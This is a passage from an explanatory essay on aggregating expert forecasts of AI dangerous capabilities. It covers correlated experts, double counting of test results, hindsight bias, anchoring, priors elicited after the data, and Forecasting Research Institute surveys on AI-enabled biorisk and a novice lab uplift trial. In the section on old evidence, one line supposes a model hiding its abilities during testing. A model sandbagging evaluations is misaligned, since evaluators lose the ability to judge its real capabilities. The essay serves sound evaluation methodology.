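Real experts fall somewhere between the five who had only one result and the two doctors who shared nothing. Decision analysts have a formula for the cases in between. Let *n* experts estimate the same quantity, such as the share of attacks that would succeed. Their errors all have variance σ², and any two of them have correlation *r*. When the errors are added up, the total contains *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

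σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If *m* experts made unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

| Experts on the panel | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent experts, which is two in this case. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, which is not a measured value, the five experts who answered the harder questions in SaferAI's Cybench pilot would have been worth about 1.7 independent ones and the nine in its later cyber study about 1.8, so the four extra experts would have added very little.

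The idea goes back to Robert Winkler's 1981 paper *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, which presents a model for combining the opinions of dependent experts. The effective number comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which calls the upper limits on a dependent panel's precision "remarkably low". The result surprised other specialists, and Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) set out to explain it geometrically in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*. They describe what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

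The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair is equally correlated, and that they are not all biased in the same direction. If every expert overestimates by ten points, the average does too, but the effective number of experts does not reflect this. The average of a dependent panel has the same variance as the average of *m* independent experts, but the two groups are equivalent in every respect only if their errors also follow a normal distribution. Clemen and Winkler think this is a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. It fits probabilities near 0% or 100% badly, so the formula suits log-odds better than percentages. The formula also requires a value for *r*, which is hard to estimate when the experts have few past forecasts to check.

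Published correlations between experts tend to be high, but they are correlations between the experts' judgements, not their errors. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Two perfect forecasters would always agree and make no errors, so a high correlation between judgements can be a sign of skill. Putting 0.9 into the formula because of these figures could make a good panel look nearly worthless.

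### What averaging leaves in place

Most organisers of panels average their experts' answers, which avoids the multiplication error because the average of five 40%s is 40%. But the average is still less precise than it looks. The usual way to estimate its precision is to divide the spread of the answers by the square root of their number. An error that all the experts share doesn't add to the spread, so this method doesn't account for it. With ten experts and *r* = 0.5, the method gives a margin of error less than a third as large as it should be. In the invented panel everyone says 40%, so the apparent margin is zero, although all five would be wrong together if the test were misleading.

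Nor do larger panels cure the problem. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, shows why with a simple model. Everybody on the panel knows some shared information, which by itself points to an estimate *s* of the true value θ. A proportion *p* of the panel, the "mavens", each have private information too, and give it a weight *w* and the shared information a weight 1 − *w*. In a very large panel the private errors cancel out, and the average settles at

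(1 − pw) × s + pw × θ

so a fraction 1 − *pw* of the error in *s* survives. If half the panel are mavens and each gives private information a weight of 0.4, then 80% of the shared error remains, with a hundred experts or a million. For a panel on AI, *s* might be the impression left by a widely read benchmark result, and the private information might be what one member knows about ransomware gangs and another about hospital networks. The average gives little weight to any of this because each piece comes from only one person, whereas all of them bring the benchmark.

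Satopää thinks it is inaccurate to describe this, as people commonly do, as counting the shared information too often. Suppose two experts share one piece of information, each also knows something the other does not, and the three pieces are independent. In the case he works through, the ideal estimate adds all three at full strength, while the simple average includes the shared piece at full strength and each private piece at half. On this account, the average gives the shared evidence the right weight and the private evidence too little. Both descriptions agree about the ratio between the weights, but Satopää's makes it clearer that the average stays closer to the starting point than the evidence warrants.

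Suppose that in the invented example each of two experts has, besides the result, a separate piece of private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each expert reaches odds of 12 to 9, or 57%. Someone who could see all the evidence would count the result once and each private piece once, which gives odds of 24 to 9, or 73%. The average of the two forecasts is still 57%, which is too low because it reflects the weight of only one private piece. An analyst who multiplies the opinions as though they were unrelated counts the result twice and gets 94%.

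Averaging experts' forecasts loses more of their private knowledge when their information overlaps less. Satopää contrasts two crowds. At a country fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was one pound off. They had all looked at the same animal, so there was little private knowledge to lose. Their errors must also have differed, because averaging would not have removed an error they all shared. In the Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of probability forecasts about world events, the forecasters knew different things, and moving the average further from 50% made it more accurate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses the amount of overlap to derive how far the average should be moved. If a panel's members know only one published test result, their average should not be moved at all, because doing so would count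 that result more than once. Formulas that try to recover private knowledge without measuring the overlap directly, such as Rilling's, correct for dependence after the forecasts are made.

### Experts who never saw the result

Keeping the result from the experts does not always prevent double counting, because they may have seen a very similar one. Suppose an expert knows nothing of the new test but has read that the model passed an older benchmark. That pass is also six times more likely if the capability is present, say 60% against 10%, so the expert reports 40%. The analyst then multiplies the odds by six for the new result and gets 80%. That would be correct if the two tests were independent given whether the capability is present.

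But the two tests may contain similar puzzles, so that a model that has memorised solutions does well on both. Suppose that, among models that passed the older benchmark, 90% of those with the capability pass the new test and 60% of those without it do. A pass on the new test is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model has the capability, and the correct probability that it does is 50%. The analyst's estimate of 80% counts the memorised puzzles twice, even though each test result was used only once.

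Broomell and Budescu's model of expert opinion implies that experts' judgements can be more strongly correlated than the tests they rely on. In the model, each expert forms a weighted average of the available cues, with some random error. For example, suppose any two of ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5. If one expert weighs the first five equally, another does the same with the other five, and neither makes random errors, their judgements have a correlation of 0.83, even though they share no benchmarks. This is because averaging five scores removes much of what is specific to each benchmark and keeps what all ten share. If each expert had read only one benchmark, different from the other's, their judgements would have had a correlation of 0.5, so reading more benchmarks made them less independent.

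Correlation between the benchmarks that two experts use is harmless if those benchmarks share a real connection with the dangerous capability, since the experts would then agree because they are both right. It is harmful when the benchmarks share a defect, such as simulated networks that nobody defends. AI benchmark scores plausibly do move together, since otherwise the method Pimpale and colleagues used to forecast Cybench scores from a chatbot contest would make little sense. But a correlation between scores cannot show how much of the common movement reflects dangerous ability and how much reflects shared defects.

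Experts can have sources in common besides benchmarks. Winkler observed that they often have similar training, look at the same data and use similar statistical tools. Peter Morris, another decision analyst whom Broomell and Budescu quote, added public reports and open discussion. In one study Broomell and Budescu describe, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages of advertising it would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. A briefing given to every expert, like the 25% baseline in the Cybench pilot, is also a common source.

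Hogarth (1978), as summarised by Broomell and Budescu, found that a new expert helps a panel most by lowering the average correlation among its members, and that this can matter more than the expert's own accuracy. By that reasoning, a panel full of people who follow AI benchmarks closely may gain more from a fraud investigator who knows something relevant but has never looked at a benchmark than from another benchmark specialist.

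### Reassuring results

Double counting exaggerates whatever the evidence suggests, so it can also make a model look safer than it is. For example, a model might do badly on a test, a result that is six times as likely if the model lacks the capability. The probability that it has the capability should then fall from 10% to 1.8%. An expert who has seen the result already says 1.8%, so an analyst who counts the result again gets 0.3%. If the analyst treats five such experts as separate sources and multiplies their evidence together, the odds fall to about 1 in 70,000.

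A drop from 1.8% to 0.3% is the same sixfold error in the odds as a jump from 40% to 80%, though it is less noticeable. A developer that required stronger safeguards whenever the probability was above 1% would apply them at 1.8% but not at 0.3%. It would also underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about six.

Shared errors are especially worrying when results are reassuring, because a model can fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools, as GPT-4 Turbo did at first on buffer-overflow flaws. Five experts who had read only that first score might all have concluded that the model was no threat, but their agreement would not have been evidence that the testers had done their job properly.

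### Looking twice without counting twice

A result can sometimes be used twice without error. Statisticians complain that people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely. *Comment* (2007) mentions critics who object to calculating a posterior from the data and then reporting its most probable value, but sees nothing wrong with the practice. Similarly, a developer may use a score to estimate the probability of a capability and then consult it again when choosing which safeguards to build, because only the first use changes the probability.

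*Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference* (2010) likewise calls "using the data twice" a rather vague concept, but it identifies a case in which the arithmetic amounts to treating the data as if they had occurred twice. This happens when someone measures how well a theory fits by asking how probable the data are according to beliefs that the data have already shaped. In the invented example, suppose the result has a probability of 60% if the capability is present and 10% if it is absent. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of the capability should give the result a probability of 15%. After seeing the result and raising the chance of the capability to 40%, the same person would give that result a probability of 30%. The probability doubles only because the result has already changed the person's belief.

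If an expert formed a view by reading the published scores, a reader who admires the expert because that view "fits" the scores makes a similar mistake. The philosopher John Worrall, discussed in the review *Error and Inference* (2011), states the general rule that a fact used to construct a theory cannot then be cited in support of it.

The problem is harder when people need the result to work out what they should have been asking. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight illustrates this with someone who gives even odds to aliens having visited Earth, and who finds the existing reports and blurry videos about equally hard to explain either way. After considering that evidence, this person should still be at 50%. That seems absurd to dynomight, who suggests dividing the possibilities more finely. One possibility is that there are no aliens and people are prone to imagining such things. Another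 is that the aliens are there but carefully avoid every good camera. The first had a prior of 9% and the second had a prior of 1%. Almost nothing else fits the evidence, so the chance of aliens drops to 10%. The total prior for aliens was 50% in both versions, but without seeing the videos, nobody would have thought to consider aliens that avoid cameras.

AI evaluators can be in the same position. They might first ask only whether a model can break into company networks, then see it break into an undefended network and realise that they should have distinguished defended networks from undefended ones. Under dynomight's approach, they would draw the distinction now and ask what probability they would have given each possibility before the test. A commenter objects that this favours whichever explanation the data suggested, and recommends using part of the data to choose the categories and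 the rest to update. Dynomight denies wanting to endorse double counting. The commenter's method is safer when there are enough tasks to split, because the evaluators can then update on results that didn't influence their choice of categories. With a single simulated attack, there may be no data to hold back, and dynomight's method works only if the evaluators can still say what they would have thought without seeing the result.

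## Can an expert set aside a result already seen?

Organisers who find that their panel has read the test results may ask its members to answer as if they had not. If experts could do this, double counting would be easy to avoid. Most of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from students answering questions about history and general knowledge, so it applies to AI evaluators only by analogy.

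### Knowing how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overstate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the 1975 experiments that established it. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes for each. One group read nothing more. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

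Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory likewise rose from 21% to 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had read the outcome rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also calculated that learning the outcome shifted the odds as much as evidence with an average likelihood ratio of about 2, and the ratio was higher for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

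What students believed about the outcome also changed how relevant they found particular facts. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed that the British had won gave this fact 5.8, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1. This may be the more troublesome finding for a panel on AI. An expert who has seen a model break into a simulated network might afterwards regard a familiar fact about company defences as decisive, and offer it as a separate reason for a high estimate. A reader would take this reason to come from the expert's own knowledge, although the expert gave it much of its weight because of the test result.

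Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and Fischhoff accepts that an outcome can properly change a judgement about what was likely. He therefore gave the same material to another 80 students and told them to answer "as you would have had you not known what happened". They still put the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had not known it. The instruction removed about a seventh of the effect, and that reduction was not statistically significant.

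Some individual results differed from the averages. Students told to disregard a British victory in the Gurkha war gave it a probability of 29.8%, almost exactly what uninformed students gave it. But those told to disregard one outcome of a near-riot in Atlanta gave it 25%, while uninformed students gave it 11%. Fischhoff attributes the weak results for the Gurkha war to chance.

Asking people to imagine someone else's ignorance worked little better. When 94 other students had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high on average. People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months after the trips, the same people remembered giving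 higher estimates than they actually had for the events they believed had happened. An expert who sincerely reports what they thought of an AI model last year may be making the same mistake.

### Warnings and other remedies

The effect is moderate. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues found an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a normal distribution, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average uninformed person does. Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's own work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment that included the instruction to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants, and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The atlas records the other two attempts, which are more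 recent and also looked at symptoms of depression, as failures.

Fischhoff soon tested whether a warning helps people set aside an answer they have seen. His 1976 report, *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People who did not know which answer was right gave the correct one an average probability of 53%. People who saw it marked, and had to respond as if they had not, gave it 62%. Fischhoff urged another group to work as hard as they could, and they also gave it 62%. He told a further group about the bias, showed them an example, and advised them to consider how the wrong answer might have fitted with what they knew, and they gave it 63%. The comparison was imperfect because the uninformed people had taken part in an earlier experiment and the volunteers had chosen their own sessions, but there is no sign that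 the warning helped.

The effect was greatest for the most surprising answers. For example, Aladdin is Chinese in the original story. People who had not been told this gave it a probability of 13%, while those who had seen it marked as correct believed they would have given it 32%. If the same holds for AI evaluations, experts will find it hardest to set aside the most surprising results, which are often the most important.

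Fischhoff's best advice was to ask oneself, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", though he admitted that he had no evidence that it worked. In 1988, Arkes and colleagues used a similar idea to reduce hindsight bias among neuropsychologists, having them write down a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been correct. Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, also note that such remedies have been effective in various areas. But even when a remedy reduces the bias, an analyst who wants to use an expert's "prior" in a calculation has to know how much the result still affects it.

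The more a result still influences an expert who tries to set it aside, the more harm it does. In the invented example from the previous section, an expert starts at 10% and should move to 40% after seeing a result with a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose asking the expert to disregard the result removes only a seventh of its weight, measured in log-odds. The expert then reports a "prior" of 34%, and an analyst who updates it on the result arrives at 76% instead of 40%. The seventh is only illustrative. Fischhoff's students knew the outcome itself, while an AI expert who has read a test score knows one piece of evidence about a capability, which may be easier or harder to put aside.

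Hindsight can also cause the opposite error. Its most direct effect is to inflate the probability of what happened, which in an evaluation is the score. Suppose that, before the test, an expert would have given a capable model a 60% chance of getting the score and an incapable one a 10% chance. After seeing the score, the expert finds it less surprising and says 70% and 25%. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 6 to 2.8, so the expert now treats the result as weaker evidence than it is. Fischhoff worried that intelligence agencies might for this reason undervalue the reports they receive and stop gathering information too soon. An expert asked for both a prior and a likelihood ratio could make both errors at once, and we have no reason to expect them to cancel.

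### Unable or unwilling?

Fischhoff concluded that people either do not notice how knowing the outcome has changed their judgement or cannot undo the change. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, suggest instead that people can often ignore information but don't want to. In a study modelled on Fischhoff's, about 70% of participants thought that using the correct answer would make their estimates of other people's answers more accurate, so they were probably not trying to ignore it.

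In a further study, participants first said whether they would use the correct answer, if they had it, to predict another person's response. The researchers then gave the answer to participants chosen at random. Only those who had wanted to use it showed hindsight bias. The researchers also ran a mock murder trial in which the main evidence was a confession on an illegally intercepted phone call. When the judge explained the consequences of allowing searches without a warrant, many jurors disregarded the call, and guilty votes fell.

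This is encouraging for anyone who has to question experts. People who forecast AI risk generally want to be right, and a test result makes their forecasts better, so they may see no point in leaving it out. An organiser can give them a reason to try by explaining that someone else will add the result later, so including it now would count it twice.

But the researchers randomly assigned only who received the answer, not who wanted to use it, so people who declined to use it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The answer was also easy to separate from everything else the participants knew, whereas an AI expert may have spent months learning from the result they are supposed to ignore. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues in which people's memories of their own estimates moved towards the correct values after they learned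 those values. The same happened when they learned only the values of other objects in the same domain. Their estimates for new objects also improved, which suggests that the bias can be a by-product of real learning. An expert who has read a dozen evaluations understands AI models better in general. That understanding is worth keeping, and it may be impossible to say which part of it came from one score.

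### Numbers supplied by others

Experts can also find it hard to disregard a number that is not a result. In a 1974 demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel in front of participants and asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale found anchoring among professionals too. They showed estate agents around a house and gave them all the same information except for the asking price. Agents who saw a higher asking price valued the house more highly, but few named that price as one of their main considerations.

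Fischhoff suggests that hindsight bias could be partly a case of anchoring. People who know what happened may start from 100% and look for reasons to go lower, and they usually stop too soon. If so, a published score and a supplied baseline, such as the 25% in the Cybench pilot, could affect an expert in much the same way. But an asking price and a careful baseline contain information, unlike the number from the wheel, so moving towards them is partly sensible.

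Critics have suspected anchoring in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI. One critic pointed out that four of them were exactly 5% and suspected that the experts had been afraid to stray far from that figure. A participant who had put the risk at 22% thought that others had treated 10%, the highest single figure on the list, as the most pessimistic view they could respectably hold.

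This is conjecture, because the tournament had no comparison group that worked without the list. The superforecasters apparently had the same material, and their median was below 0.5%. The critic replies that superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, but the experts may instead have been persuaded by the same arguments as the people who made the earlier estimates. Many of those estimates came from the effective altruism movement, and by the critic's reading of the tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended its meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The evidence that members of the public were suggestible is stronger. Their median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples. Because both changed at once, it is unclear which mattered. It is also unclear whether experts would have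 reacted the same way.

### The problem of old evidence

Even an expert with perfect self-control would have to know what the request means. Philosophers have discussed a version of this difficulty since 1980, when Clark Glymour raised the problem of old evidence in his book *Theory and Evidence*. His example was the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that the point where the planet comes closest to the sun advances slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists have regarded this as strong support for the theory ever since. Glymour asked how it could be, if support means raising a probability. Bayes' rule for a theory H and evidence E is

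P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Einstein was already certain of E, so P(E) and P(E | H) were both 1, and P(H | E) equaled P(H). On this calculation, the orbit did not make the theory more probable.

The previous section used the same arithmetic to show that a second update on a known result is worthless. A model's benchmark score is still evidence of its abilities after everyone has read it, and Glymour's problem is that the arithmetic seems to imply otherwise. The formula shows only whether a result should change anyone's mind again, not whether it supports a claim.

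One reply, defended by Colin Howson among others, is to use the probabilities a person would have had without knowing the evidence. On this view, Mercury's orbit supports relativity because someone who didn't know about the orbit would have become more confident in the theory on learning about it. An organiser who asks an expert for a prior after the results are out is likewise asking for the probability the expert would have given without knowing them.

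The objection is that there may be no fact about what an expert would have believed without seeing the result. An expert might be asked how dangerous Mythos Preview would seem if they did not know about its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They could imagine that the AI Security Institute never ran the test, that it kept the result secret, or that the model failed, and each could lead to a different estimate. They would also have to decide whether to set aside related knowledge, such as Anthropic's programme to secure critical software and sceptics' responses to the published evidence. Someone who believes that a model can do one thing, and that any model able to do that can also do another, cannot consistently give up the belief in the second ability without giving up one of the other two beliefs. Neither logic nor the rules of probability determine which one.

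In some cases, an expert asked for a prior on H also has no earlier belief to recover, because nobody had thought of H before the result. For example, an evaluator might never have considered whether a model could hide its abilities until a strange test result made them think of it.

The objection is more serious for some experts than for others. If an expert read a single score yesterday and remembers what they thought the day before, it is fairly clear what they would think without the score. It is much less clear for someone whose whole view of AI was formed by a series of such scores.

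Daniel Garber proposed a different solution in 1983. Ordinary probability theory assumes that people know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, which nobody does. Garber dropped this assumption. On his account, Einstein became more confident in 1915 because he discovered that his theory implied the already known orbit. An AI expert can learn in the same way. Someone who has known for months that a model solved a certain task may work out only today that no model could have solved it without planning many steps ahead. The expert can then raise their estimate without counting that result twice, provided they had not already given it this significance. Two forecasts from the same person can therefore legitimately differ even if no new test has taken place.

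Critics of Garber's proposal object that it explains why someone changes their mind at a particular time, but not why Mercury's orbit supports relativity for a student who learns about both on the same day. For AI tests, researchers can fill part of this gap without imagining that an expert hasn't seen the result. The likelihood ratio depends on how often models with and without the capability get such a score, and researchers may be able to estimate those frequencies from other models. They would still need a prior, though, and that again raises the question of what the expert would have believed without seeing the result.

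### Priors written after the data

Statisticians face this problem when they ask a scientist for a prior. James Berger, a leading Bayesian, remarked in 2006 that they typically ask after "the expert has already seen the data". The philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes him in *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* and asks whether the experts are supposed to try to ignore the data. She argues that it is hard to see how a prior formed after the data can represent separate information, because it would only repeat what the likelihoods already contain.

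Stephen Senn, a statistician she also quotes, makes the point by reversing the usual procedure. One could show a client the data, ask for the posterior, and calculate the prior from it, rather than ask for the prior and compute the posterior. He calls this "downdating" and considers it as respectable mathematically as the usual order. But it is no more reliable than the assumption about how much of the evidence the expert has absorbed. In the invented example, an expert who has absorbed the whole result says 40%, and dividing the odds by 6 gives back the original 10%. If the expert has absorbed only half of the evidence and says 21%, the same division gives about 4%, which is too low.

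Bayesians disagree about whether anyone may revise a prior after seeing the data. Senn thinks a strict Bayesian may not, because if any possible result would make you wish you had chosen a different prior, yours was wrong from the start, whatever result you actually get. I. J. Good recommended imagining every possible result in advance and choosing a prior you would still accept after any of them, though he allowed exceptions. Dennis Lindley was willing to modify a prior that led to an unacceptable posterior. David Cox saw nothing inconsistent in changing a prior, but warned that doing so could make even very surprising effects seem plausible in hindsight, which is close to what Fischhoff found.

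Andrew Gelman, replying to Mayo, defends revision as part of building a model. A researcher starts with a provisional model, which includes the prior, and checks its conclusions. If some of them make no sense, the researcher must know something that the model leaves out, and should add it and start again. Senn answers that this creates a hidden problem whenever the conclusions do look sensible. The researcher then keeps the provisional prior and reports the result as though no data could have changed it, which makes the conclusion look firmer than it is. A panel forecasting AI capabilities would have the same problem if it planned to reconsider its assumptions after an odd result, got the result it expected, and never mentioned the plan.

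Gelman's defence of revision also supports dynomight's approach of dividing up the hypotheses after seeing the data. Someone may know that defended and undefended networks differ and still write down a single probability for both. The test result then only reminds them of a distinction that belonged in their prior. One reader of dynomight says that the number you wrote down is sometimes not your real prior, and that the data help you work out what your real prior is.

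However, the same freedom to revise a prior after seeing the data lets people get whatever answer they want. When Mayo reposted *Can You Change Your Bayesian Prior?* two years later, a commenter compared revising a prior to revising a premise in a deductive argument, which nobody considers a misuse of logic. Mayo replied that circular arguments are also valid but give no reason to accept their conclusions. She asked what would stop people from arranging the posterior they want if they may use the data to shape the prior.

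In *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, Gronau and Wagenmakers accept using data to compare two priors, but they call it "double-dipping" to choose the better one and then analyse the same data with it. Their example is an experiment by a nine-year-old, Emily Rosa, on healers who claimed to feel a "human energy field". The healers had to say which of their hands, hidden behind a screen, was closer to hers, and they were right in 70 of 150 trials, slightly worse than chance. Gronau and Wagenmakers compare a cautious believer, who expects success rates just above one half, with an optimistic believer, who expects them to be near three quarters. The actual result was about five times as probable under the cautious prior. By the same reasoning, an organiser may use a benchmark result to see which expert's prior predicted it best, but adopting that prior and then updating it on the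 same result would use the result twice.

A critic of dynomight argues that choosing one model after seeing the data is a mistake because it amounts to giving that model a probability of 1 and its rivals a probability of 0. The critic thinks it more honest to keep both the old and new versions and average their answers, weighting each by how credible it was beforehand and how well it predicted the data. This still requires someone to judge how credible the new version would have seemed before the data suggested it, which is Glymour's problem again. The critic's simpler remedy avoids that problem by splitting the data and updating only on the unseen part, but an expert who has read a complete evaluation report has no unseen part left.

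### What a reported prior can mean

A probability that an expert wrote down before a result appeared is a prior with respect to that result, whatever the expert now remembers. A prior given afterwards is the expert's current opinion about what they used to think or might have thought. It can be sincere and well reasoned and still be heavily influenced by the result.

A prior reported after seeing the result still has some use, because the likely direction of its error is known. When people try to disregard something they have learned, their estimates usually stay too close to it. The expert's real prior was therefore probably lower than the reported one if the result was alarming, and higher if it was reassuring.

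This lets us put limits on the right answer. Suppose the likelihood ratio is correct and the reported prior already includes somewhere between none and all of the result's effect. The analyst should update fully if it includes none and leave the number alone if it includes all, so the correct posterior must lie between the reported prior and the figure that a full update would give. For the expert who says 34% in the example above, that range is 34% to 76%, which contains the right answer of 40%. A range that wide may still be enough for a decision if both ends fall on the same side of the level at which a developer would require stronger safeguards. The limits fail if the expert overreacted to the result, or tried so hard to disregard it that the reported prior ended up below the real one.

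## What happened when experts forecast results before seeing them?

A sealed forecast is one recorded before the forecaster can know the result, so nobody has to reconstruct the forecaster's prior later. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has collected forecasts about AI from people who did not yet know the results. Two of its surveys concern biological risk, and in both cases researchers soon had a result to compare with the forecasts.

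### A threshold that a model had already reached

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the design of the first survey. The institute recruited 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under thirteen suppositions about what language models could do.

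The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought no model would reach this level until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, had found that OpenAI's o3 already did.

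TIME reports that the survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025, and that participants did not know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was already testing AI systems for this ability. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives a slightly different order of events in its abstract, which says the researchers compared models with virologists because of what the survey had found. On either account, the experts answered without knowing the result. They did know about earlier models and biology benchmarks, so their forecasts were independent only of the result of this comparison.

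The two probabilities, 0.3% and 1.5%, also imply something about how likely the experts thought the result was. If E is the epidemic and C is the supposed test result, then

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)

Someone who puts P(E) at 0.3% and P(E | C) at 1.5% can't consistently give C a probability above 20%, because the formula's first term, P(E | C) × P(C), would then exceed 0.3% on its own. Medians needn't obey the formula, since the median answers to two questions may come from different people, but these medians fit it well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a memo on the same study, specifies that the supposed results would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants expected them at least four years later.

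Once o3 had matched the virologists, readers could properly use the conditional forecast for that result, which was 1.5%. TIME went further and told its readers that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. Part of that fivefold increase reflects how learning the result would change forecasters' beliefs about the world. Whatever help AI could give attackers in early 2025 was available whether or not anyone had run the comparison.

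There are also reasons to doubt the 1.5% itself. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts to complete a survey they were told would take 5 to 15 hours, and only 3% did. People willing to spend that long on AI and epidemics may take the danger more seriously than their colleagues. This could affect the size of the increase as well as the baseline, since someone who thinks AI matters a great deal is more likely both to volunteer and to think that a test result matters.

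The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if a model scored well on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus in a laboratory. That order looks strange, though one could defend it by saying that a model with such a score would also help skilled attackers. A simpler explanation is that people struggle to distinguish finely between probabilities of around 1%, in which case the multiplier of five is less exact than it sounds.

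### Did the experts keep their word?

An expert who says that a result would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5% has in effect committed to raising their estimate if that result occurs. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates, and that this would take months. It does not appear to have published any answers.

The nearest substitute is the baseline from the institute's second survey, which began after August 2025, when o3's result had been public for several months. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The first panel gave the same figure before anyone knew how o3 compared with virologists. If the second panel had known about o3 and shared the first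 panel's conditional forecasts, its baseline should have been near 1.5%, and perhaps higher, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people.

The institute has not published how far the two panels overlapped, so the comparison doesn't show that any expert went back on an earlier forecast. The second panel included virologists, who may have different views, and some of its members may never have heard of o3's result. But the comparison does suggest that 1.5% should not be treated as what experts came to believe once the condition was met, since only the second panel could have known that it was.

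### A trial in a real laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One of its researchers helped lead an experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, on whether such scores translate into uplift for beginners. In the experiment, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks working on five tasks that together model how a virus is made from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models' safety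 classifiers were switched off.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these two percentages. Hong and colleagues had also needed their own prediction to decide how many participants to recruit. The last column divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it.

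| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
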